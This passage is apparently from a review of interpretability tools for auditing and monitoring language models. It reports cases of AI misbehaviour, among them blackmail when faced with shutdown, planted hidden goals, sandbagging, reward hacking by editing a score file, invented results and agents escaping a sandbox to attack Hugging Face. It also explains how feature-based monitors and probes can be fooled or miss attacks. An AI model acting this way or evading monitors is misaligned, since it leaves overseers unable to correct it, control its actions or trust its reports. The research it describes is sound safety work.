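| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, transcoder | 0.64 | 0.35 |

The paper's main example is a request about how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment. Four of the eight strongest features in Gemma 2 2B concerned biology, and the attack removed all four. A monitor that relied on those features would have let the request through. But the attack searched among activations between those of several rewordings, and there may be no sentence that produces the activation it found. Patching has the same problem, since it can also put a model in a state that no input would produce.

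The theorem is about the reliability of a checking procedure, although the title suggests an impossibility theorem. It assumes that each number in a layer's input can vary independently within a fixed interval. If the procedure returns a limit of δ, no number in the replacement's output differs from the corresponding number in the original's by more than δ, for any input within those intervals. The procedure checks one layer at a time, and it may fail to prove a limit that holds.

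For GPT-2's SAE at layer 1, Ladner and Althoff could typically prove a limit below 1, though rewording the prompt shifted the model's own activations by similar amounts. In later layers, both the limits and the errors that the attacks actually produced were worse, so the procedure's caution can't fully explain the worse limits.

The calculation also works out how weak or strong each feature could become within the intervals. A feature is certain to stay in the top 20 if fewer than 20 others could reach its lowest possible value. Even after Ladner and Althoff retrained GPT-2's layer 6 SAE for this kind of test, they could guarantee only two or three of the top 20. The retraining did cut the proven limit on the SAE's error by about 90% and the number of features it used at a time by 81%.

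Some of the instability comes from the models themselves. GPT-2 predicted a different next word after 21% of the single-word changes, and a faithful replacement should do the same. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and say that the intervals they can handle are still too small to link the layers into a proof about a whole model. They also say that even a faithful replacement might lack a feature for some unsafe concept. Their results are a serious warning for anyone building a monitor that attackers will try to fool, but they matter less for explaining a single incident, where the prompt is fixed and researchers can check the explanation on the original model.

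### Why evaluation is an open problem

Barez and colleagues call evaluation methods and safety benchmarks the most pressing open problems in the field. They argue, in part, that researchers score each method by a different measure: SAEs by how well they rebuild activations, circuits by how much behaviour they recover, and steering vectors by how much they change the output. All three can be used to steer a model, but these scores don't show which steers best. Researchers also tend to present selected examples without reporting how often the method failed, and readers may reward explanations for being persuasive.

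This matters most when a team finds nothing. If a search of a transcoder finds no circuit for deception, the model may still have one, because the transcoder can reach the same output in a different way from the model. Barez and colleagues want reports to state exactly what the team searched, for example that it found no deception circuit among the highest-scoring 10% of connections.

The survey proposes judging every method on five criteria: whether its estimates match the effects of real interventions, how much behaviour it covers, whether it is stable (gives the same result when repeated), whether the parts it finds are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use the explanation. Stability is easy to neglect, but checking it takes fairly little work, at least for small models, because researchers can simply change the random seed or reword the prompts. Running all five tests would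 take a lot of work, and the survey acknowledges that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary.

A shared benchmark also needs cases where researchers already know the correct explanation. They can build toy models with known mechanisms, but a method that works on those may fail on a large model. For ordinary models, Barez and colleagues leave open whether there is a single true explanation to compare against. Auditing exercises with a planted goal are a compromise, because the team that trained the model knows what it planted but not everything else the model learned.

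## Auditing a model and explaining its misbehaviour

Before releasing a model, a company may audit it, which means searching for harmful or unintended behaviour without knowing what form it will take. If the auditors find some, they also have to explain it, because a model that misread its instructions needs a different fix from one that ignored them.

### Why Sonnet 4.5 didn't resort to blackmail

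Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) includes an investigation that went through all the usual steps. In the test it examined, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant, and the emails reveal that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. Earlier Claude models sometimes threatened blackmail, but Sonnet 4.5 never did in 180 runs, 30 on each of six versions of the prompt.

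At least three reasons could explain why the model didn't resort to blackmail. It might not have noticed the opportunity, it might have rejected blackmail as wrong, or it might have realised that this was a test. It wrote that the situation was a test in 71% of runs, but that doesn't show that the realisation affected its decision.

The researchers then read the model's activations with the J-lens, a tool that lists words the model is disposed to say. While the model was reading about the affair, the list included "leverage" and the beginning of "blackmail", which suggests that the model represented the opportunity for blackmail. Early in the prompt, the list had also included "fake" and "fictional". To test whether representing the scenario as fake affected the model's behaviour, the team ablated the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "benchmark".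 The share of runs in which the model wrote about a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

So suspicion was one reason for the good behaviour, but not the only one, because in most of the altered runs the model still refused and wrote that blackmail was wrong. The 7% comes from one scenario and from altered activations, so it doesn't measure how often the model would resort to blackmail in a real office. The model may also use words like "fake" to judge whether an action is dishonest, in which case the ablation removed more than suspicion. An auditor repeating the experiment should also ablate 28 unrelated words for comparison.

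### Four teams and a planted goal

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran an exercise in which, unlike in that investigation, the organisers knew the right answer in advance. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to aim for high scores from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned from invented documents that reward models give higher scores to answers with odd features, such as chocolate in every recipe. It also learned to include these features and to hide its reason for doing so.

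Four teams investigated the model without knowing the goal. The exercise covered both access to the model's internals and access only through exchanging text with it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the goal.

Four results are too few to separate the value of the tools from the skill of the teams. The interpretability tools also benefited from access to the model's training documents, which an outside auditor might not have. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the tools worked by leading auditors from the model's odd behaviour to the documents behind it. The interpretability team's sparse autoencoder (SAE) had also been trained on those documents, unlike the SAE in a later replication, *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025).

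AI agents can play the same game many times because each run starts without memory of the answer. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools found the goal in 13% of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. It had used this game while developing the agents, so they may do worse on a new one.

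The replication used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, and its goal was harder to uncover by prompting. In the original exercise, getting the model to write the user's next message revealed the reward-model preferences in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a third-person text about the assistant revealed them in 11.4%. Neither method worked on the replication once Sheshadri and colleagues had trained it to resist questioning. They found an SAE feature that was active when the model added needless decimal places or recommended films, and also when it read the invented documents. In the unmodified Llama, though, the same feature responded mostly to technical text, including chemistry. Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the goal themselves, and they say they don't know whether the feature would have helped someone who hadn't planted it.

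### Larger audits, with mixed results

AuditBench contains 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery, a secret preference for Russia's interests or scepticism about AI regulation. Each model learned its behaviour from either documents describing it or example conversations, and then had either milder or stricter training against confessing it, which gives four versions of each behaviour. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses at the end of a run, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right.

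| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a second model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with prompts from a second model | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with prompts from a second model | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't need access to activations. Interpretability tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training, where five of them raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stricter training, they lowered it by three or four percentage points. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these.

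Some individual results were better. For one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with an SAE and 14 with activation oracles, which answer questions in words about a model's activations. But two of the prompting tools succeeded in 15.

Sheshadri and colleagues also found that agents can fail to use good evidence. One planted habit was to write code that passes its tests by hardcoding the expected answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger agent or a person might have followed up on this clue, so the low scores don't show that the tools found nothing. However, such narrow training can leave traces that are unusually easy to read, and misbehaviour that develops in ordinary training may be harder to find.

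Auditors did badly in a game where they had to identify which of five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test of ability. Two of the models were sandbagging. *Auditing games for sandbagging* reports that the auditors classified one model correctly using prompts and deception probes, and two when they could also retrain the models. Labelling all five as not sandbagging would have got three right. The UK's AI Security Institute says that probes and sparse autoencoders were useful in the game but could be fragile and easily confused.

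Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring result, though from an easier test. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a person and an auditing agent examined five models using Anthropic's usual methods. They caught all three that had learned to sabotage the company and cleared the two harmless ones. None of the saboteurs had learned to hide what they were doing, so the result provides little evidence about whether these methods would catch a model that conceals its aims.

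### Tools that answer in words

An SAE gives an auditor a list of labels, which can be hard to turn into an explanation. Newer tools produce sentences instead. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a copy of a language model to take activations and a question as input and answer in ordinary language. The training tasks include answering yes-or-no questions and predicting the text before or after the activation's position.

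*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses an oracle to ask whether a model believes it is "in evaluation or in deployment". The researchers take activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the network. They ask the question with the two options in each order, in case the oracle favours whichever comes last, and compare the scores it gives to the two answers.

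An oracle can appear to report what a model is thinking when it is only guessing from the text of the prompt. Suppose the prompt mentions a company with an obviously invented name. The oracle can recover the name from the activation, infer that the prompt looks like a test, and answer "evaluation", even if the model under study never drew that conclusion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this text inversion and says it makes oracles hard to evaluate. Oracles can also have blind spots. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles that can't put particular concepts into words, even though the activation may contain them.

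Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) don't need a question from the auditor. They learn to describe activations well enough for a second model to rebuild them. But their descriptions can contain falsehoods. One description cited phrases, such as "Wearing my white jacket", that weren't in the text. An invented phrase may still convey the right topic or style, which helps the second model rebuild the activation, so training rewards it. An auditor can check claims about the text by rereading it, but has no similar way to check claims about the model's reasoning. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions instead of relying on single claims. NLAs also take a lot of compute, since they generate hundreds of tokens for every activation.

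In the planted-goal game, agents with NLAs but without the training data found the goal in 12 to 15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents with other interpretability tools. This is a better test than the original exercise because the auditors couldn't look up the training documents. At a 13% success rate, 20 independent runs would have a 94% chance of including at least one success, but the auditor would then have to recognise the right answer among up to 19 wrong ones.

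### The J-space

The J-lens produces single words instead of sentences, and its calculation is simpler than training a second model. It starts from a small change to the residual stream at some layer and measures how much the final stream changes, both at that token and at later ones. Averaging over many tokens and 1,000 prompts gives one matrix per layer:

J = average of (change in final stream / change in stream at this layer)

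Leaving out a rescaling step, the score for every word in the vocabulary is then

scores = W J h

where h is the activation and W is the matrix that normally turns the final stream into scores. Suppose that pushing an activation in a certain direction raises the score for "fake" by 3 units on one prompt, 1 on another and 2 on a third. The average of 2 shows how strongly that direction disposes the model to say "fake", now or later, whatever the prompt. The logit lens skips J and applies W directly, which works well in late layers but poorly in early ones.

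Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction at each layer. The J-space consists of the activations you can get by adding together positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activations.

The J-space is small but has a large effect on some kinds of reasoning. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the J-lens before the model gives its answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed to "6". Swaps like this worked on 70% of two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

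These directions might work only because they resemble the model's wider representation of a concept. To check, the team built representations of concepts without the J-lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. They then asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the parts inside the J-space, which held only 6 to 7% of the variation, put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the parts outside it did so in 5%.

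*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* is named after a neuroscience theory in which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its specialised parts. Anthropic takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. *J-Space*, an outside walk-through, agrees that the results don't settle the question. It also repeats a small example of the method on an open model.

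The main problem for an auditor is that much of what a model does never passes through the J-space. The team showed Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When asked, the model identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo, instead of Gabriel García Márquez, as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Anthropic acknowledges that a well-practised kind of misbehaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way. The lens also covers only concepts that fit in one token, and gives little readable output in the first third of the network. An auditor who finds no suspicious words therefore can't rule out hidden misbehaviour.

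Suspicious words can mislead too. In the model with the planted goal, "reward" and "bias" were among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" They never appeared in a comparison model. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew which words to look for, and most of the other top 25 were ordinary words such as "assistant" and "chat".

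Another experiment used a model that had read documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat through trial and error. Words such as "fake" and "secretly" appeared on harmless coding requests, even before the trial-and-error training began. Anthropic treats these words as signs of deceptive intent, but before that training they might show only that the model associated coding with what it had read.

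### Does the model know it is being tested?

Internal evidence has changed Anthropic's audits most visibly on evaluation awareness. As in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, NLAs suggested that Claude Mythos Preview suspected tests more often than it said. In a test of whether Claude does something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, NLA descriptions showed signs of suspicion 16% of the time, though the model never wrote this down. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems, and below 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

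The last figure is a useful check, because an NLA that reported suspicion regardless of the input would have reported it in real conversations too. But it doesn't rule out text inversion. Test problems look different from most conversations, and an NLA might be describing how artificial the text is instead of how the model interprets it. Comparing the tests with real coding sessions of similar length and style would be more convincing. The blackmail experiment is stronger evidence here, because ablating the suspicion changed the model's behaviour.

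Goodfire draws a similar conclusion about suspicion that models do write down, in Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety* (May 2026). An invented example shows how the inflation could arise. Suppose a model says it is being tested in 60% of test runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 6% of the others. The measured rate is

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%

If the model suspects nothing in real use, the true rate could be 6%, twice the measured one. This estimate assumes that suspicion causes the difference. The runs in which the model voices suspicion may also have the most blatant temptations, which it would have resisted anyway. Researchers therefore need to change the suspicion while keeping the scenario the same.

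Developers can't solve the problem of evaluation awareness by training models not to mention tests, since a model might still suspect that it is being tested without saying so. In June 2026, Goodfire proposed logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, as another way to monitor evaluation awareness. Logits could in principle show that a model came close to mentioning a test.

### What internal evidence can settle

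System cards, the reports that companies publish with new models, often describe strange behaviour that has several possible explanations. In one case from the Claude Opus 4.5 card, an auditing agent invited the model to search for anything it was curious about, and the model looked up interpretability research. The agent returned fabricated results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model mentioned none of these claims and instead reported progress that it had made up.

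While the model was reading the results, the J-lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". This suggests that the model took the results for a prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. The output alone might suggest that the model believed the bad news and covered it up to protect Anthropic, but the J-lens evidence makes that explanation less likely. It doesn't explain why the model invented good news instead of saying that the results looked false.

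In one case from the 2026 audit of Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but cheated by editing the file that contained the score. It could have misunderstood what the file was for or known that it was faking a result. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), "realistic" appeared in the J-lens over the sentence in which the model decided to make the edit, and "manipulation" appeared as it typed the false values.

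Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible. Together the two words are evidence against an innocent misunderstanding, but they aren't conclusive, because programmers also use "manipulation" for any handling of data, and a model filling in what it thought were sample values would try to make them realistic too. Neither word explains why the model chose to cheat. Investigators could ablate these directions and see whether the model still edits the file, or tell it plainly that the file is a record of real results and see whether it stops.

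In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task. Anthropic reports that NLAs showed it thinking about how to avoid detection. If the NLAs were right, the cheating would be hard to explain as a misunderstanding.

### Finding rare failures

All these investigations began with behaviour that somebody had already seen, but rare behaviour can be expensive to find. Suppose a model deletes a user's files once in 10,000 runs. An auditor who simply repeats the task needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. At 10 cents a run, that costs $3,000 for one kind of failure on one task.

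Goodfire claims a thirtyfold reduction in rollouts, or runs of the model, in the title of *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (May 2026), by Aranguri and Pernice. That would bring 30,000 runs down to 1,000 and the cost to $100. The reduction is unlikely to be the same for every failure. Predicting how often a failure happens is also different from producing an example of it, which investigators need to study the activations behind it.

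An earlier Goodfire method, model diff amplification (August 2025), is meant to find such examples. It exaggerates the difference between two versions of a model, such as those before and after a round of training. For instance, if training raised the score of a harmful next word from 1 to 2, an auditor could raise it further to 5, which would make the word much more likely to appear. The exaggerated model may also do things that neither real version would ever do, so the auditor still has to check that the released model can produce the same behaviour by itself.

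## Monitoring a model in use

No audit can cover every prompt a model will receive after release, so companies also monitor their models in use. They can have a second language model read each conversation and flag the worrying ones. This can double the cost if the second model is about as capable as the first, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026). A probe, a small classifier that detects a property from a model's activations, costs far less because the model has to compute those activations anyway. It might also detect something that doesn't appear in the model's written output.

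The amount of text is itself a problem. Goodfire notes that Anthropic had to deal with 481 million transcripts when it investigated its models' cyber incidents.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Companies have relied heavily on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour. Booth, in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, compares it to the scrap paper a student uses for a maths problem. He writes that models can be selective about what they write there when they suspect someone is watching, and that they can increasingly do without it. Anthropic's interpretability team gave a similar reason for its new priorities. Goodfire says that newer models appear better at controlling their chains of thought, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. It also cites a counterargument from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that written reasoning may be highly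 informative even when it isn't faithful.

In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues at Goodfire and Harvard measured one kind of gap between what a model writes and what it has already worked out. They gave multiple-choice questions to two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. They cut off each chain of thought at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They ran a probe on the activations up to that point, told the model to answer immediately, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash read the text and report which answer, if any, the model had settled on.

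On MMLU-Redux, where most questions test recall, the probe and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, while the reader caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started low and improved gradually. The researchers then compared how fast the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose during the reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the two benchmarks was much weaker for GPT-OSS, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227.

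Boppana and colleagues call the reasoning on the easy questions performative, which is a harsh word for writing out the working when the model already knows the answer. They had also told the reader to report no answer until the text contained one, so a model that states its conclusion last will always show a gap. The result for hard questions is fairly reassuring, because the text kept up with the activations when the model needed to reason. Models also backtracked or suddenly realised something almost exclusively in answers where the probe showed a large change of belief.

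On the recall questions, the probe could predict the full DeepSeek-R1's answer almost from the beginning of its reasoning, but started near chance on a version with 1.5 billion parameters. If more questions become easy as models improve, their written reasoning may reveal less about how they reach an answer. Such probes can also reduce the cost of running a model. Stopping the model once the probe's confidence was high saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

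### Building a probe for Gemini

Google DeepMind's probes detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the work has informed probes that Google now runs on Gemini in public use. For the labelled examples, security experts collected attack requests and harmless questions that resemble them, such as how hackers carried out the Equifax breach of 2017. The researchers added ordinary chat and coding prompts to teach the probe to ignore them. They recorded activations at one layer in the middle of the model.

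A probe scores each token, and the team has to combine these scores into one for the whole prompt, which is hard when a prompt may contain a million tokens. In the invented example below, ordinary tokens score −1 and the probe flags anything above 0. One prompt contains a harmful request of ten tokens that each score 5. The other is harmless but has a single odd token that also scores 5.

| How the scores are combined | Harmful request | One odd token |
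|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | −1.00, missed | −1.00, passed |
| Highest single token | 5, flagged | 5, false alarm |
| Highest average of any ten tokens in a row | 5, flagged | −0.4, passed |

The team chose a version of the third method in which the probe also learns which tokens to weight more heavily. Training a probe directly on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

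The last step is to set the threshold. Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. Suppose a lower threshold would catch another 5% of attacks but flag another 1% of ordinary prompts. With one test set of each kind, the change would reduce the weighted error by 5 × 5 = 25 and increase it by 1 × 50 = 50, so the team would keep the higher threshold. This makes sense for a product with a huge number of innocent users, but it also means a probe can have a low weighted error and still miss many attacks.

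| Method | Ordinary long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks over several turns missed | Reworded attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Highest single tokens | 7.8% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
| Chosen probe | 1.2% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

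The chosen probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models. The paper says that a close variant of the probe outperforms all of these models, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro have lower weighted errors in its own table. It would be fairer to say that the probe comes close to them overall, does better than Flash on long attacks, and does considerably worse on reworded attacks.

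The two can also work together in what the team calls a cascade. The probe passes prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error are wide and overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

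### Probes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Rakuten

Booth reports that Anthropic uses probes as guardrails that flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user. Kramár and colleagues tested a design by Cunningham, Peng and others at Anthropic, which uses the highest value of a moving average of the token scores. It missed 1.7% of long attacks, but it also flagged 13.6% of ordinary long prompts and 75.4% of harmless conversations about security. These results come from Google's data and Google's model, so they don't measure how often Anthropic's own system makes mistakes.

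OpenAI uses probes mainly to watch its own agents. Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, describes a four-layer system that the company presented on 29 October 2026. Probes run first, set to catch as many cases as possible even if this causes false alarms. A language model then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If the case still looks serious, an investigating agent goes through the full history and can run code. For sensitive work, a further automated check compares the transcript with network records before anyone gets an alert.

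OpenAI doesn't yet know how well its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the second layer a random 5% of the traffic that the probes don't flag. This is a sensible way to estimate what the probes miss. If the reviewer finds five bad cases in the sample, the probes probably missed about 100 in all. The sample is much less useful for very rare failures. If the probes missed only ten cases, there would be a 60% chance that the sample contained none of them.

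The company built much of this after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, during an evaluation in which its misbehaviour monitors were switched off. When it replayed the recorded activity through the new system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox in the recording, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody independent has published a check of this reconstruction. The September incident is better evidence because it happened while the monitors were running. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system flagged a model's unauthorised internet connection within 15 minutes, and that a person began investigating three minutes later. Neither case shows how much the probes contributed, because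 the other layers also read the text.

Goodfire's best-known deployment has the narrower purpose of detecting personal data in messages. Goodfire has worked on it since 2025 with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, so that Rakuten doesn't pass the data on to outside providers. According to the podcast Latent Space, which interviewed Goodfire staff, the probes classify individual tokens, presumably because Rakuten needs to know which words to remove. They have to work in both English and Japanese. Goodfire couldn't train them on real customers' data, so it used synthetic examples and had to hope that the probes would work on real messages too.

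Goodfire advertises probes built on sparse autoencoders in the title of its report on the project. The Latent Space interview also covered why such probes sometimes do worse than classifiers trained on raw activations, including on personal data. This fits Google DeepMind's experience with harmful prompts. Rakuten's problem still suits probes, because personal data is common and people mostly agree on what counts as a name or an address.

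### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor with low error rates can still produce mostly false alarms if the behaviour it detects is rare. Suppose a monitor flags 94% of bad sessions, in which the model misbehaves, and 8.7% of safe ones. The table applies these invented rates to 100,000 sessions.

| | 1 session in 1,000 is bad | Half of sessions are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad sessions flagged | 94 | 47,000 |
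| Bad sessions missed | 6 | 3,000 |
| Safe sessions flagged | 8,691 | 4,350 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.1% | 91.5% |

The second column is plausible. Goodfire found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs when it tested Kimi K3 and two other open models on three common agent benchmarks. Its definition seems broad, since its examples include recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. Still, a monitor that works well for filtering such runs could be useless as an alarm on customer traffic, where serious misbehaviour is presumably much rarer.

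A company could have a language model read only the sessions that the monitor flags. If 1 session in 1,000 is bad, monitoring 100,000 sessions at 3 cents each would cost $3,000 and reading the 8,785 flagged ones at 15 cents each would cost about $1,320, compared with $15,000 for reading them all. If the language model recognises 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones, it would pass on about 85 real cases and 87 false alarms, so roughly half of the alerts that reach a person would be correct. This assumes that the monitor's errors and the language model's errors are unrelated. If they tend to misclassify the same sessions, more of the alerts will be false.

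### New inputs, rare events and missing labels

Kramár and colleagues found that no method was best on every kind of new input, and that training on more varied examples helped only partly. The probe they chose missed a quarter of the multi-turn attacks in the test, even though its training data included such attacks. A company therefore needs to retest its probes as its users and models change.

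A probe may also detect nothing beyond what is already in the text. *rogue ai agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on LessWrong, reports internal signals of risk in agents before they acted, including features for password changes and account permissions. A conversation about changing a password would activate such features even if the agent had no bad intentions. The post does not establish whether these signals can catch failures that current monitors miss. Goodfire claims that its reward-hacking probes catch cases that a model reading the chain of thought misses.

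A probe's miss rate is hard to measure when the behaviour it is meant to detect is rare. A team can estimate the false alarm rate precisely because ordinary traffic provides plenty of safe sessions, but it might have only 30 confirmed cases of the behaviour. Even if the probe catches all 30, the test can't rule out a miss rate of nearly 10%, because a probe that misses one case in ten would still have about a 4% chance of catching them all.

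The team may have no confirmed cases of deception. A security expert can usually recognise a request for help with an attack by reading it, but a false statement is a lie only if the model internally represents it as false, which reading the statement doesn't reveal. Researchers can instruct or train a model to lie, but a probe trained on these examples may detect instruction-following or role-playing instead of deception.

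Goodfire had an easier version of this problem with reward hacking. It made simple synthetic code examples and used the difference between average activations as its direction. It then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated the direction, and found ones about computer makers designing machines to do well on speed tests and about an image program that cheated by hiding information. These passages do not resemble the original code examples, which is good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure. A similar search could show whether a direction for deception responds to more than role-play, but it would not supply cases in which a model deceived someone of its own accord. Real incidents could supply such cases, but there are few, and they include only deceptions that somebody noticed.

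## Using interpretability to shape training

In February 2026, Goodfire proposed using interpretability during training, before a model has learned to produce the bad answers that a monitor could catch. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes ordinary training as guesswork, in which developers train a model, test it, change the data and train it again. Under intentional design, they would use evidence from inside the model to see what it is about to learn from each example, and then decide how much of that it should learn.

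For each example, training calculates a gradient, which shows how to change the model to make that text more likely. Goodfire compares the gradient with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to estimate how much the example would strengthen each feature. In Goodfire's illustration, maths solutions written in pirate-speak would strengthen features for maths and for talking like a pirate, but also for encouraging language and for phrases that begin with "So".

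Goodfire reports that deleting the pirate part of each update eventually fails, because the data still reward pirate-speak and the model finds another way to represent it. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* describes the alternative of removing the model's incentive to learn the unwanted habit. Goodfire admits that a developer could simply rewrite the solutions in this case. Habits that nobody has noticed in the data are harder to correct.

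A successful intervention changes the targeted behaviour and leaves the model's other abilities and behaviours mostly unchanged. To tell whether the targeted behaviour has really changed, the company also needs a check that was not used in training and still works afterwards.

### Removing one lesson from a reward

Most of Goodfire's experiments concern preference training. A developer collects pairs of answers to the same prompt, labels one answer in each pair chosen and the other rejected, and trains the model to favour the chosen kind. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). The labels don't record why one answer is better, so if the chosen answers happen to contain more emojis, the model may learn to use them.

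Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, start from a standard formula for the ideal result of such training:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The constant β sets how closely the model must stay to its old behaviour. Suppose β is 1 and a model has two equally good answers, a plain one it gives 80% of the time and one with emojis it gives 20% of the time. Based on the preference data, the plain answer gets a reward of 1 and the emoji answer gets 2. Reward shaping subtracts λ × s from the reward. The developer chooses λ, and s is the reading of a probe or an SAE feature for emojis, which in this example is 1 if the answer contains any and 0 if not.

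| λ | Reward, plain | Reward, with emojis | Emoji answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 8% |

When λ is 1, the model keeps its previous behavior. When λ is 2, it learns to avoid emojis, which it would not have learned from the data alone.

Bhalla and colleagues argue that several other methods work on the same principle. Data filtering removes the examples with emojis, or only the emojis. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "use emojis" to the training prompts and leaves it out after training. Because the prompt already accounts for the emojis, training does less to make the model use them by default. Steering the model towards emojis during training has the same purpose.

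### Persona vectors

Anthropic published a version of that last method in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as flattery. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can find the vector automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between average activations, as in the Texas example, at the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

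A company can use the vector for a trait such as flattery to monitor the trait or to suppress it after training. It can also add the vector during training and stop adding it afterward. If the added vector already supplies the flattery found in the training data, the model can fit the data without changing its weights to become more flattering.

Later researchers have used similar vectors to choose training data. *Concept Influence* (2026), from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that simple methods based on probes identify influential examples about as well as the classical calculation does, and more than ten times faster. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on only the 5% of a public set of conversations that a vector ranked as safest. The model was reportedly as capable as one trained on the full set and had a much lower score for "evil" answers, though training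 on the full set had increased harmful answers by only about 2%.

### Tracing a behaviour back to its examples

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, from April 2026, extends persona vectors from character traits to any behaviour. It studies OLMo 2 7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) whose training data and intermediate versions are public. After DPO, the model often complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. The flaw arose unintentionally, and Xiao and Aranguri (2026) call it distractor-triggered compliance in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*.

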